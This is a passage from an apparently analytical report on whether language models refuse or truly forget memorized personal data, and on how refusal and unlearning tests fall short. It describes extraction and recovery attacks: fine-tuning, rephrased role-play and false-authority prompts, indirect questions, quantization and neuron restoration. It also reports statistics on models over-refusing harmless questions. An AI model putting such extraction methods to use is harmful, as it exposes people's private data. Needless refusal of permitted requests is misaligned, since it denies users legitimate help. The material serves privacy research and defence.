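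Qwen3-8B comes closer to a test of restraint because it refused most of the time. The number of addresses it leaked still rose from 1 to 10, while its refusal rate fell by about five percentage points. Leaks can rise sharply with only a small drop in refusals because the refusal rate is an average over all answers, and a single answer is enough to leak an address. Even if a model refuses four times out of five, an attacker who asks repeatedly will get many answers.

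The training may also have been more closely related to the test than the paper suggests. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the questions as free of personal information, but their example asks for a named person's birthday. Although the birthday is public and harmless, training a model to recall details from people's names exercises much the same skill that it needs to recall their email addresses. The reward also favours guessing, because a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer.

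The study has other limits. It covers only email addresses from one English-language corpus, the emails of a single American company, and counts only exact matches. The Enron emails have been public for years, so models may have seen them more often than most people's correspondence. The researchers also compared each original model with whichever checkpoint (a version saved during training) recalled the most addresses. This somewhat exaggerates the gain, but the jump from 31 to 74 is too large for that choice alone to explain.

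### Email addresses and random strings

A study of smaller models found a similar effect and suggests it may have a limit. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught six models with about 0.1 to 4 billion parameters names and email addresses from the Enron corpus. They then trained the models on Wikipedia text until they recalled fewer of the addresses. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on data the models had generated, with no real private records added, recall of the target addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points.

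The researchers controlled what the models had seen, so they could test whether the models were remembering addresses or only guessing better. They applied the same weight changes to two matching models, only one of which had trained on the target addresses. Recall rose from 42 to 63 percent in that model and did not improve in the other, whereas better guessing would have helped both. The gain persisted when the people in the fine-tuning data were different from those in the test.

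Li and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they replaced the addresses with random strings unrelated to the names. It was also weaker after unlearning. Phone numbers are also unrelated to their owners' names, so this sort of training may bring back far fewer phone numbers than email addresses. Nobody has yet tested that on a large model.

### Queries, fine-tuning and weights

How useful restraint is depends mainly on what an attacker can do with the model. Most people can only send prompts. The company sees every request and can limit how many a person sends, close accounts and update its defences. OpenAI took five days to widen its filter after the report from Dropbox. Restraint is most useful against prompting because it stops ordinary users from receiving memorized data by accident and forces attackers to make many attempts, which gives the company time to respond. The results for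 ChatGPT and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show that it can't be the only protection, even against people who can only send prompts.

A fine-tuning customer can change the model's behaviour but doesn't get a copy of the model. OpenAI and Google both offered fine-tuning on these terms for the models Liu and colleagues tested. A company can screen the customer's training data, but screening would probably not have flagged Woolf's novels or a set of trivia questions. The company still controls the output, however, and Gemini's filter lowered some of the scores in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* even after fine-tuning. Before giving the customer access, the company could also test each fine-tuned model on a sample of records the original is known to have memorized and compare the results with the original's. That would catch the kind of change Zhang and Mireshghallah found, which doesn't show up in refusal rates.

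Someone who has the weights faces none of these controls. They can train the model on anything, run it without filters and make unlimited attempts unseen. They can also use methods that a company's service doesn't allow. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes an attack that depends on controlling the hidden formatting around a chat, which a company's service normally adds. Ahmed and colleagues mention earlier work that recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B by choosing tokens in a way that the services they tested don't offer.

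Someone who has a model's weights often doesn't need an attack to get around its restraint. Meta published the base version of Llama 3.1 405B alongside the instruction-tuned one, so anyone who finds the tuned model too restrained can use the base model. A developer also can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to deal with memorized personal data before release, because afterwards restraint will protect that data only from users who aren't trying to extract it.

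## Refusing compared with forgetting

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could use unlearning methods to try to make the model forget the personal data it has memorized. If this worked, there would be nothing left to extract, however people prompted the model or trained it further. But tests suggest that the common methods mostly leave the data in the weights and make it harder to reach, much as refusal training does.

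### The model that never saw the data

Suppose a developer trained a model on a dataset D and now wants to remove a set of records F, called the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if the result is indistinguishable from a model trained on D without F. (Training is partly random, so the two need not have identical weights. The unlearned model only has to be one that training without F could plausibly have produced.)

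Retraining without F meets this standard by definition. Retraining is expensive, so developers use cheaper approximations. Researchers often test these on small sets of invented facts, for which they can afford to train the comparison model.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, apply a similar standard to single facts. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Had it been 1949, the training texts would have said so, and the trained weights would have been different. After perfect unlearning, the weights would not depend on the answer in any predictable way. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, removal is complete when

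I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a phone number, this means that nobody could learn anything about the digits from the weights, by any method.

This standard does not require the model to refuse anything. A model that never trained on Jane Doe's phone number would reply that it doesn't have the number, or generate a made-up one. A model that refuses questions about her in particular behaves differently from the never-trained model, and its refusal is a trace of her data. The standard also allows correct guesses, such as an email address built from her name and employer.

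Suppression has a different aim. It lowers the chance that the model outputs the information, whatever the weights contain.

### How unlearning changes a model

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. Ordinary training shifts the weights to make the next token of a text more likely, and gradient ascent shifts them to make it less likely. Because this can damage everything else the model knows, developers usually combine it with ordinary training on a retain set of text that the model should still handle well. Deeb and Roger write the combined loss as

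loss = −(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)

where α sets how strongly to protect the retain set. The difficulty is that the first term has no lower limit. Reducing a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million improves the score as much as reducing it from near-certainty to one in a thousand. At that point the model would almost never output the phone number anyway, but training keeps changing the weights.

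Negative preference optimization (NPO) was designed to be more stable. It resembles the preference training in *ParaPO*, but without a paraphrase for the model to prefer. For a memorized passage x, the loss is

loss(x) = −(2/β) log σ( −β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) )

where π and π₀ are again the probabilities from the model in training and from its frozen copy. At first, NPO pushes the probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. With β at 0.1, the push has weakened to about a quarter of that strength by the time the log-probability has fallen by 20. The model therefore has less reason to keep changing after the passage has become unlikely.

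Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains some of a model's layers to produce activations that are useless to later layers when the model processes text from the forget set. On other text, it keeps the activations close to what they were. This makes the model's internal processing break down when the topic comes up, instead of teaching it a different answer.

Kuo and colleagues designed Proactive Privacy Amnesia (2025) for personal data. It finds the tokens in a memorized phone number or address that matter most for recalling the rest, reduces their probability, and then trains the model on a substitute. Changing only a few tokens should damage the model less than applying gradient ascent to the whole record. Kuo and colleagues report that the method protected phone numbers more reliably than home addresses. Unlike a refusal, a substitute doesn't reveal who has asked for protection,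 but an invented phone number may belong to somebody else.

Some unlearning is refusal training. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a method from Hefei University of Technology for models that handle both images and text. The researchers replace the private answers in the forget set with refusals such as "I don't know" and fine-tune the model on these refusals. They then discard the weight changes that conflict most with what the model should retain. They tested the method on 1,000 invented people with generated faces. Shi Zenglin, who leads the team, acknowledges that a model answering "I don't know" may only have learned to refuse. Leading questions drew out less of the targeted information after the treatment, but successful refusal training would have the same effect.

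The same team found that a model can score well on forgetting because it is broken. One model treated with an older method answered a question about where somebody lived by repeating a single word, and gave the same word when asked the colour of a person's hair in a photograph.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They assembled facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. After making a model unlearn all of them, they retrained it on four fifths of the facts (628) and tested it on the other fifth (157). Retraining on some facts shouldn't teach the model the others, so if it recalled those too, they must still have been in its weights.

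The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods: gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The researchers considered only unlearning that cost the model at most 5 percent of its accuracy on other material. They measured success as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. This rate overstates how much of the knowledge survived, because the questions were multiple-choice and a model can score by guessing. If the original model scored 80 percent on questions with four options, a model that remembered nothing would score about 25 percent, for a recovery rate of 31 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 70 percent. After subtracting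 chance from both scores, the unlearned model would have kept about 83 percent of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the information would still be there.

The results were better for invented birthdays, the test closest to personal data. The researchers fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and years of birth, then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35 percent with the other two methods. A model that had never trained on the birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent after the same retraining, so these two methods seem to have removed nearly all the birthday information.

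A phone number from a web page is more like the historical dates, because the model learned it in its original training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easier to reverse. They tested only one fine-tuned dataset, but if they are right, unlearning may work for a company that fine-tuned a model on customer records and much less well for the developer of the original model.

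The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* suggests that unlearning breaks the link between a question and its answer but leaves the structure that supports the answer in place. Training can then restore the link more easily than it can teach the material again, which would explain the recovery.

Failure to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. To see whether hiding facts separately for each person would defeat their test, Deeb and Roger built a model that stored birthdays in its early layers and learned to hide some of them using its later layers. Hiding reduced accuracy on the targeted birthdays from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83 percent. The test therefore worked in that case, though the hiding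 was artificial.

### Recovery by asking differently

An attacker who can't retrain a model may still recover information by changing the question. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested this with invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on questions and answers about 200 such authors, then used four methods to make it unlearn two of these authors, about whom there were 40 questions. The methods included SimNPO, a simplified version of negative preference optimization (NPO), and AltPO, which adds a reward for plausible alternative answers.

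They first compared each unlearned model's behaviour with that of a model never trained on the two authors, on a scale where 1 is best. Then a second model rewrote the 40 questions in eight styles, including role play and false claims of authority, and revised the attempts that failed. A third model judged how much of the true answer each response gave away.

| Unlearning method | Similarity to never-trained model | Responses judged to leak |
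|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO had a nearly perfect similarity score, even though three quarters of its responses counted as leaks. But the leakage figures probably overstate how much the models remembered. The judge scored responses from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. When a person checked ten responses, the judge was right about seven. In one of the errors, the judge counted a response as a leak even though it got the occupations of an author's parents wrong. The model said they were an architect and a journalist, but they were a florist and a game developer.

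Some of the facts are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a successful attack is a model stating that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but a model not trained on facts about him might give the same answer. Gupta and colleagues report the leakage rate before unlearning, but not the rate for a model that never trained on the two authors. Without that second rate, nobody can tell how much of the 72.8 percent is guessing. Guessing can't explain everything, though, because after NPO one response reproduced a long sentence about the influence of an author's parents word for word.

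The researchers also translated the plain questions into seven languages and counted leaks in only 2.95 percent of responses. They found none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, but they measured leaks by word overlap, which could miss correct answers written in another script.

Another approach is to ask for something that follows from the forgotten fact. A model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is on. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built a benchmark of such indirect questions and tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their forgetting score is

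1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

expressed as a percentage. It is negative if the model improves. The table gives the scores of three methods on Llama 3.1 8B for direct questions and for three of the six kinds of indirect question.

| Method | Direct | Chain of facts | Eliminating alternatives | Reasoning backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
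| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

A developer who asked only direct questions would conclude that NPO had removed most of the knowledge, although the model kept about 70 percent of its accuracy when it had to eliminate alternatives or reason backwards. RMU did not show this pattern consistently. It did badly on direct questions and well on elimination here, but on the 32-billion-parameter model it scored 51 on direct questions and 30 on elimination. Indirect questions clearly reveal knowledge that direct ones miss, but it is hard to predict what each kind of question will reveal.

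These scores compare the model with its state before unlearning, not with a model that never knew the facts, so a correct guess can again look like remembered knowledge. One question asks which continent a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of. The name alone suggests Europe, so a model could answer correctly even after perfect unlearning.

Inference raises a similar difficulty. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can use related facts to work out one that appears to have been erased. If the developer chose to keep those related facts, even a model that never saw the erased fact could draw the same conclusion. Unlearning would then have met its standard, but the person concerned would still be exposed.

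Qian and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are also vulnerable to recovery attacks. One of the attacks in the benchmark uses quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. Unlearning methods are designed to change the weights very little, to avoid damaging the model. If the changes are smaller than the rounding step, the rounded model is the same as it would be without unlearning. People routinely quantize published models to run them on ordinary computers, so some could undo unlearning without meaning to.

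### Inside 23 unlearned models

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look directly for knowledge it was meant to forget. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, who were in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined public models that had been made to unlearn knowledge useful for hacking. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

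The study used a benchmark of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some unlearned models scored close to 25 percent when they had to choose a letter, no better than guessing. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

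The study also examined how the knowledge was hidden. Some methods had created something like a hidden trigger, so that text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's processing. With others, including gradient ascent and NPO, the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers and was suppressed just before the output. In some models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning brought back some of the suppressed answers.

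Restoring neurons is inconclusive because it puts back part of the original model, and perhaps some of the knowledge with it. A second intervention is more convincing because it only removes something. Two of the unlearning methods had shifted the activations in one consistent direction on cybersecurity questions. When the researchers removed this shift, the correct answer ranked first on 72 to 84 percent of the questions, up from 32 to 47 percent, according to 新智元.

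This evidence is less direct for personal data. Picking the right answer out of four is much easier than producing a ten-digit number, so a model might retain enough to do only the first. Knowledge of hacking also consists of many connected facts, while a phone number is a single isolated fact. Nine of the 23 models did not keep most of their answers by this measure, so the methods differ in effect.

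### Whether the tests put the information back

Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion that unlearning is usually shallow. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), they argue that some tests add new information to the model and so teach it what it had forgotten. They also found that results vary considerably between tasks and that some tests rely on misleading correlations. In their view, existing tests can make unlearning look worse or better than it is.

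This objection is strongest against tests that retrain a model on the forgotten material itself. Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid the problem by testing only facts left out of the retraining. Using a model that had never seen the birthdays, they confirmed that retraining on some did not reveal others. They could hardly run the same check on historical dates, because it needs a comparable model that never learned them. Retraining may have taught the model a little about those dates, but that is unlikely to account for a recovery rate of 88 percent.

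Other studies recovered knowledge without any retraining on related facts. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, describes fine-tuning unlearned models on school maths problems, which contain nothing about hazardous topics. The models' scores on hazardous questions rose for five of six unlearning methods. With one method the model also improved on general knowledge, so it may just have become more capable. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) developed ways to extract hazardous knowledge from unlearned models without changing their weights, so the extraction can't have retaught the models anything.

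The maths experiment also partly supports Feng and colleagues. On closer reading, only 40 to 47 percent of the recovered answers appeared genuine. In the others, the model contradicted itself or produced nonsense and happened to pick the right option. Multiple-choice scores therefore exaggerate recovery, and the true figures in several of these studies are probably lower than published.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no standard test reliably distinguishes suppression from real forgetting. A good test would be easier to build for personal data than for most knowledge. Phone numbers, for example, are hard to guess, and one person's number reveals almost nothing about another's. Researchers could plant invented numbers in a model's original training data, make the model unlearn them, retrain it on half of them and test it on the rest. They could then repeat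 the retraining and test on a model originally trained without any of the numbers. If the first model recovered more numbers than the second, the extra ones would have come from the first model's weights.

### Attempts at more precise removal

Researchers at the University of Maryland try to calculate what the unwanted data did to the weights and then undo it. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, starts from a checkpoint saved before the model had seen the data. They train this checkpoint on the forget set F and record how the weights change. If θ_c is the checkpoint, θ_c,F the same checkpoint after training on F, and θ the finished model, the unlearned model is

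θ_new = θ − α(θ_c,F − θ_c)

where α sets how much of the change to subtract. An older method, task vectors, does this with the finished model instead of a checkpoint. But the finished model already knows the data, so training it on them again says little about how it first learned them. The Maryland researchers report that theirs beats existing methods on several benchmarks.

The developer must have kept suitable checkpoints, which most large developers probably do. A more serious problem is that models memorize repeated phone numbers best, and these appear throughout training. Only a very early checkpoint would be free of them, and the weights change so much afterward that the calculated effect may no longer match the real one.

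*Erase or Hide?*, presented at ICLR 2026, found that common unlearning methods turn some existing neurons into ones that only suppress the forgotten answer, while leaving the neurons that support the answer unchanged. The paper's own method penalizes this change during unlearning, so that training has to weaken the original support instead. The paper reports that the resulting unlearning withstands later retraining better, including retraining by an attacker.

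Another option is distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of the unlearned model. The new model starts from random weights, so it does not inherit any structure in the unlearned model that never affects those outputs. However, this is close to training a model from scratch, and few developers could afford to do it for every data removal request.

Developers could also prepare for removal before training. Anthropic and AE Studio have tested a method called GRAM, which adds groups of extra neurons to a model and stores each category of sensitive knowledge in its own group. Deleting a group should then delete that knowledge. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. GRAM is meant for broad subjects with both good and harmful uses. Personal data would be harder to separate because the developer would first have to find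 it in the training text, and could then leave it out of training instead.

### Two aims under one name

Some of the confusion about unlearning arises because the word can mean either removing information from a model's weights or suppressing it in the model's outputs. Both are difficult. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two goals and argues that unlearning is not a general solution for controlling what a model produces.

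Training a model to refuse to reveal private information does not make it forget that information, or vice versa. Removing every trace of Jane Doe's email address from the weights doesn't stop the model from guessing it or looking it up. If the developer trains the model never to give out private addresses, Jane receives fewer unwanted emails, but anyone with the weights may still be able to recover her address. She may care mostly about the emails, but someone hiding from a violent former partner also needs their home address removed from the weights if the weights are public.

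On the present evidence, gradient ascent, NPO and RMU mostly suppress what a model learned in its original training, and to that extent they are a form of restraint. They do remove some of it, since every method in Gupta and colleagues' study reduced leakage somewhat, and Li and colleagues found in *Sleeping Secrets* that later fine-tuning revived email addresses less after unlearning. But a developer who publishes weights can't rely on these methods to keep a determined attacker from the data.

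As a restraint, unlearning also has a disadvantage compared with general refusal training, because the developer has to know which records to target, as with refusal by name. But unlearning doesn't require the model to judge the request, so there is no decision for a false excuse to change. Gupta and colleagues' attacks show that rewording a request can still change the result.

Deeb and Roger recommend that anyone who proposes an unlearning method state whether it is meant to remove information or to make it harder to access. It would be useful for developers to state this too when they announce that a model has forgotten somebody. If the person's data was part of the model's original training, developers should be able to show that retraining the model on other people's records doesn't restore that person's records.

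## How refusal is tested, and what the tests miss

Developers who train a model to withhold personal data usually test it with a refusal benchmark, a fixed set of requests that the model should decline. The score is the share it declines. Such a benchmark is easy to run because the tester doesn't need to know what the model has memorized, but for the same reason, a good score may have little to do with memorized data.

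### Private data in the prompt

TrustLLM, a benchmark from 2024, includes a privacy-awareness test of 560 prompts. Each prompt gives the model the role of database manager and lists private details of five invented people, such as their bank account numbers or home addresses. An outsider then asks for one of these details, often giving an official-sounding reason such as a census. Half the prompts also contain a strict privacy policy. A refusal counts as safe and an answer containing the requested detail counts as unsafe, according to aiXamine's *PII Awareness*, a guide to a testing platform that uses these prompts.

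This is a reasonable test for a company that wants to give an assistant access to customer records. But the people are invented and their details are in the prompt, so the model has nothing to recall from its training data. In *Can LLMs keep a secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues call the leaking of details from a prompt an inference-time risk. It arises because assistants now read their users' emails, calendars and meeting notes, and it would exist even if a model had memorized nothing.

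An experiment by Cooper and colleagues shows why such tests can't measure memorization. They asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages included in the prompt, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model repeated both kinds at the same rate, so whether a model repeats text from its prompt doesn't show whether that text is in its weights.

Summaries of test results can blur the difference between following confidentiality instructions and withholding memorized training data. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) assessed over 50 models and reported "privacy weaknesses" in Google's Gemini 2.0. Gemini scored low on the 560 prompts, especially those without a privacy policy, but that is no evidence that it would reveal a phone number from its training data. The platform also averages the tests in each category into one score. Its privacy category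 includes the *Enron* test, 400 prompts that try to draw out memorized email addresses. A model could raise its privacy average by following confidentiality instructions better, even if it recalled just as many Enron addresses as before.

Scores of this kind depend heavily on the instructions a model is given. *Trilemma* (2026) tested seven open-weight models as agents that had private facts in their context and had to weigh confidentiality against honesty and finishing a task. Only one sentence of the system prompt changed between conditions. Without an instruction to keep the facts confidential, 71 percent of the agents disclosed them. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29 percent, and a strong one to 1 percent.

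### When a correct answer counts as a leak

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model to reason step by step affects its refusals. They compared five instruction-tuned models with ten reasoning models, all with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the privacy test, each prompt gave personal details of five people, such as email addresses or credit card numbers, and then asked for one of them. Some prompts also included three examples in which an assistant answered such questions, or three in which it refused.

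The table shows how often the models gave the requested detail. Supervised reasoning models learned from written-out reasoning, and distilled ones learned from a stronger model's outputs.

| Models | No examples | Examples of answering | Examples of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 86.3% | 96.5% | 22.4% |
| Supervised reasoning | 96.7% | 88.2% | 82.7% |
| Distilled reasoning | 81.5% | 49.7% | 5.1% |

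Kini and colleagues call every such answer a leak, but many of them look like ordinary help. In their sample prompt, the user lists five people's email addresses and then asks for one of them, and the system prompt only tells the model to be a helpful assistant. OpenAI's Model Spec has a model comply with a very similar request in the alumni directory example, because the user already has the information. The last column is the fairest test, since the examples of refusing at least show the model what the tester wants.

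In another test from the same study, the supervised reasoning models refused 82.7 percent of harmless questions about everyday ethics, compared with 0.5 percent for the instruction-tuned models. Yet the same reasoning models gave out the personal details in more than 80 percent of cases, even after being shown examples of refusing. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that often refuses will also protect personal data.

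### Refusal rate and leak rate

Testing with memorized data solves only part of the problem, because a refusal rate is not a leak rate. For a single request, the two are related by

leak rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of answers that are correct

where the last term covers only the requests that the model does not refuse. A refusal benchmark measures the first factor and ignores the second. The table uses invented numbers to show how far apart the two rates can be.

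| Case | Refusal rate | Correct when it answers | Leaks per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses often, has memorized little | 90% | 1% | 1 |
| Refuses often, has memorized much | 90% | 50% | 50 |
| Refuses rarely, has memorized nothing | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses rarely, before further training | 10% | 10% | 90 |
| Same refusal rate, after further training | 10% | 25% | 225 |

The model that has memorized nothing gets the worst refusal score but is the only one that leaks nothing. The first two models get the same score, though one leaks 50 times as much as the other. The last two rows match what Zhang and Mireshghallah found in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose refusal rate stayed the same while its recall of email addresses more than doubled.

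Refusals are also harder to count than leaks. Zhang and Mireshghallah counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of a fixed set of phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm not able". A response that begins "I cannot be certain" and then gives the right address would count as a refusal, while a response of only "That's private" might not. The two researchers did not calculate a refusal rate for the test in which models listed any addresses they knew, because a model can refuse by returning an empty list. "I don't know" is also ambiguous. Deniz and colleagues accept it in their tests for made-up facts but count it as a failure in their tests for excessive refusal. In a test of restraint, it could mean that the model is withholding a phone number or never had one. A tester who has the real number can avoid most of these difficulties by checking whether it appears in the output.

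### Measuring capability and propensity together

A leak rate still depends on how hard the tester tries. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* introduces PropMe, a framework that tests the same model both with and without an attempt at extraction. The researchers applied it to three base models whose full training data are public: Comma, with 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma that its developers trained further, mostly on Danish; and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They used five settings:

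- no prompt at all
- a single common word, such as "The"
- everyday sentences written by volunteers
- sentences that resemble the training data but come from sources the model has not seen
- the first 50 tokens of a training document

The last setting measures capability, and the other four measure propensity. The researchers removed any everyday or similar sentence that appeared in full in the model's training data, because it could have triggered recitation just as a real training prefix would. For OLMo 3, this removed 826 of the 2,000 everyday sentences.

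In each setting, a model produced 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens, and a search tool looked for matches in the whole training corpus. The index for OLMo 3 takes up 52 terabytes and took more than 60,000 hours of processor time to build. But the search finds recitation that the usual extraction test misses, because that test only checks whether the model continues a document with the words that come next in the original. After a training prefix, the models reproduced the next 50 tokens in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of outputs, while 9.0 to 13.6 percent of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from somewhere in the corpus. A model given the start of one person's web page might therefore recite somebody else's, and the usual test would record a failure to extract.

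To compare the settings, PropMe uses a propensity score,

PM = p / (p + c)

where p is the amount of recitation in a propensity setting and c the amount after a training prefix. A score of 0 means that the model recited nothing in the propensity setting, and 0.5 means that it recited equally in both. The main measure of recitation is a form of near-verbatim recall. Unlike in the studies of books, it is the share of the model's output, not of the original text, that lies in long, almost exact matches. The researchers average it over all the training documents that the search retrieves.

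With no prompt, Comma's near-verbatim recall was 0.035. After a training prefix, it was 0.029. So

PM = 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.029) ≈ 0.55

which suggests that Comma recites slightly more when nobody is trying to extract anything. The difference between 0.035 and 0.029 is within the range of chance, however, so the safer reading is that the two settings produce about the same amount.

All five settings are easier to compare by the share of outputs containing a match of at least 50 tokens. DFM Decoder has two rows because the researchers compared its outputs with its Danish and English training data separately.

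| Model and training data | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentences | Similar sentences | Training prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| DFM Decoder, English | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| OLMo 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Natural sentences draw out far less training text than training prefixes do. In three of the four rows, the models recite at least as much with no prompt as they do after a prefix. In the exception, DFM Decoder mostly writes Danish when it has no prompt, so there is little English to match.

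Most of what the models recite without a prompt is boilerplate. Of 100 matching outputs the researchers inspected from OLMo 3, 72 were coding exercises or code. Comma's were mainly software licences, code and template pages. This makes the high figures less worrying for privacy, but boilerplate doesn't fully explain them. After the researchers excluded anything that looked like code, OLMo 3 still produced long matches in 8.7 percent of outputs without a prompt and 6.3 percent after a prefix. When they counted only passages whose first 50 tokens occur once in the training data, the figures for Comma were 6.6 percent without a prompt and 5.1 percent after a prefix. The researchers did not measure how many of these passages contained personal data.

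The propensity score is easy to misuse as a measure of safety. If Comma became twice as easy to attack, so that c rose to 0.058, its score would fall from 0.55 to 0.38, which would look like an improvement. A developer who made the model harder to attack but left its unprompted recitation unchanged would get a worse score. The researchers recommend always reporting p and c with the score. They also warn that the score is unstable when p and c are both small. At p = 0.002 and c = 0.004 it is 0.33, and raising p by 0.001 brings it to 0.43.

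PropMe has two further limits as a test of restraint. First, it covers only base models, and the researchers warn against applying the results to models with later training. They mention a study by Aerni and colleagues that did test chat models and found that up to 15 percent of the output from harmless prompts overlapped with web text. However, that study counted any match of at least 50 characters, which is fewer than ten words of English. Second, short matches are hard to interpret. The sentences PropMe used as prompts were not in the training data, yet their longest match with it was 6.5 to 8 tokens on average, not much shorter than a phone number. To test for memorized phone numbers, researchers need to start from particular records instead.

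### What a sound test needs

Testing refusal first requires a set of records that the model has memorized. Researchers can plant invented records in the training data, or take real ones from a public corpus and confirm that the model's base version can produce them. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a model that reveals no records is withholding them or never memorized them.

The test also needs decoys that are as easy to guess as the real records. Cooper and colleagues give a way to calculate how many. They score each text by how probable the model makes it, and compare the score of a suspected training text with those of N similar texts from outside the training data:

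p-value = (1 + number of outside texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p-value means that guessing is an unlikely explanation. With 100 decoys, the p-value can't be lower than 1/101, or about 1 percent. A tester who checked 200 records at that level could expect up to two false alarms even if the model had memorized none of them. With 2,000 decoys, the lowest possible p-value falls to 0.05 percent, and the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.1.

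Testing each record only once can miss leaks. In PropMe, about a tenth of single outputs after a training prefix contained a long match, but 21 to 36 percent of the prefixes produced a long match at least once in ten tries. A tester should therefore count a record as leaked if any attempt reveals it, and publish the number of attempts. Testing too few records can also miss leaks. If a model leaks none of 200 randomly chosen records, its leak rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent (at 95 percent confidence). If those records were drawn from a million memorized phone numbers, as many as 15,000 could leak.

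Attempts to extract training data should come from people who know how the model was defended and can change their approach when an attempt fails. A fixed list of prompts mainly tests whether the developer has dealt with the attacks on the list. Lee and colleagues cite a defence that blocked every word-for-word copy of the training data and so passed the obvious test perfectly. Attackers still extracted memorized information by asking for a slight change of style. For personal data such as a phone number, a tester should check whether the output reveals it in any form.

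Developers also have to repeat the test after further training. For example, a test of GPT-4o before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it would have missed most of what the model had memorized of *Coraline*. Kini and colleagues' results show that the effect of further training is hard to predict. After examples of refusing, supervised reasoning models disclosed personal details nearly four times as often as instruction-tuned ones, while distilled models disclosed them much less often.

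Finally, a test has to count the harmless requests that a model refuses, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the 560 privacy prompts. Deniz and colleagues run four separate tests for excessive refusal, with 3,090 safe prompts in total, many of which resemble unsafe ones. For memorized data, the most informative harmless requests would be ones that a restrained model is likely to mistake for extraction, such as requests for a company's helpline number, a phone number in a document the user has supplied, or the text of a famous poem.

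Extraction attempts are probably rare, so mistaken refusals can outnumber correct ones even when the error rate is low. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt to extract personal data, and the model refuses all of these but also 1 percent of the others. It will refuse about 100 ordinary requests for every extraction attempt. Developers can reduce the harm to ordinary users by having the model leave out only the private detail and answer the rest, so a test should also distinguish partial answers from complete refusals.

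Zhang and Mireshghallah met most of these requirements, but they did not measure how often the model refused harmless requests or test it against attackers who adapt to it. They also checked general ability with only 60 questions, too few to rule out a modest decline.

### What developers have published

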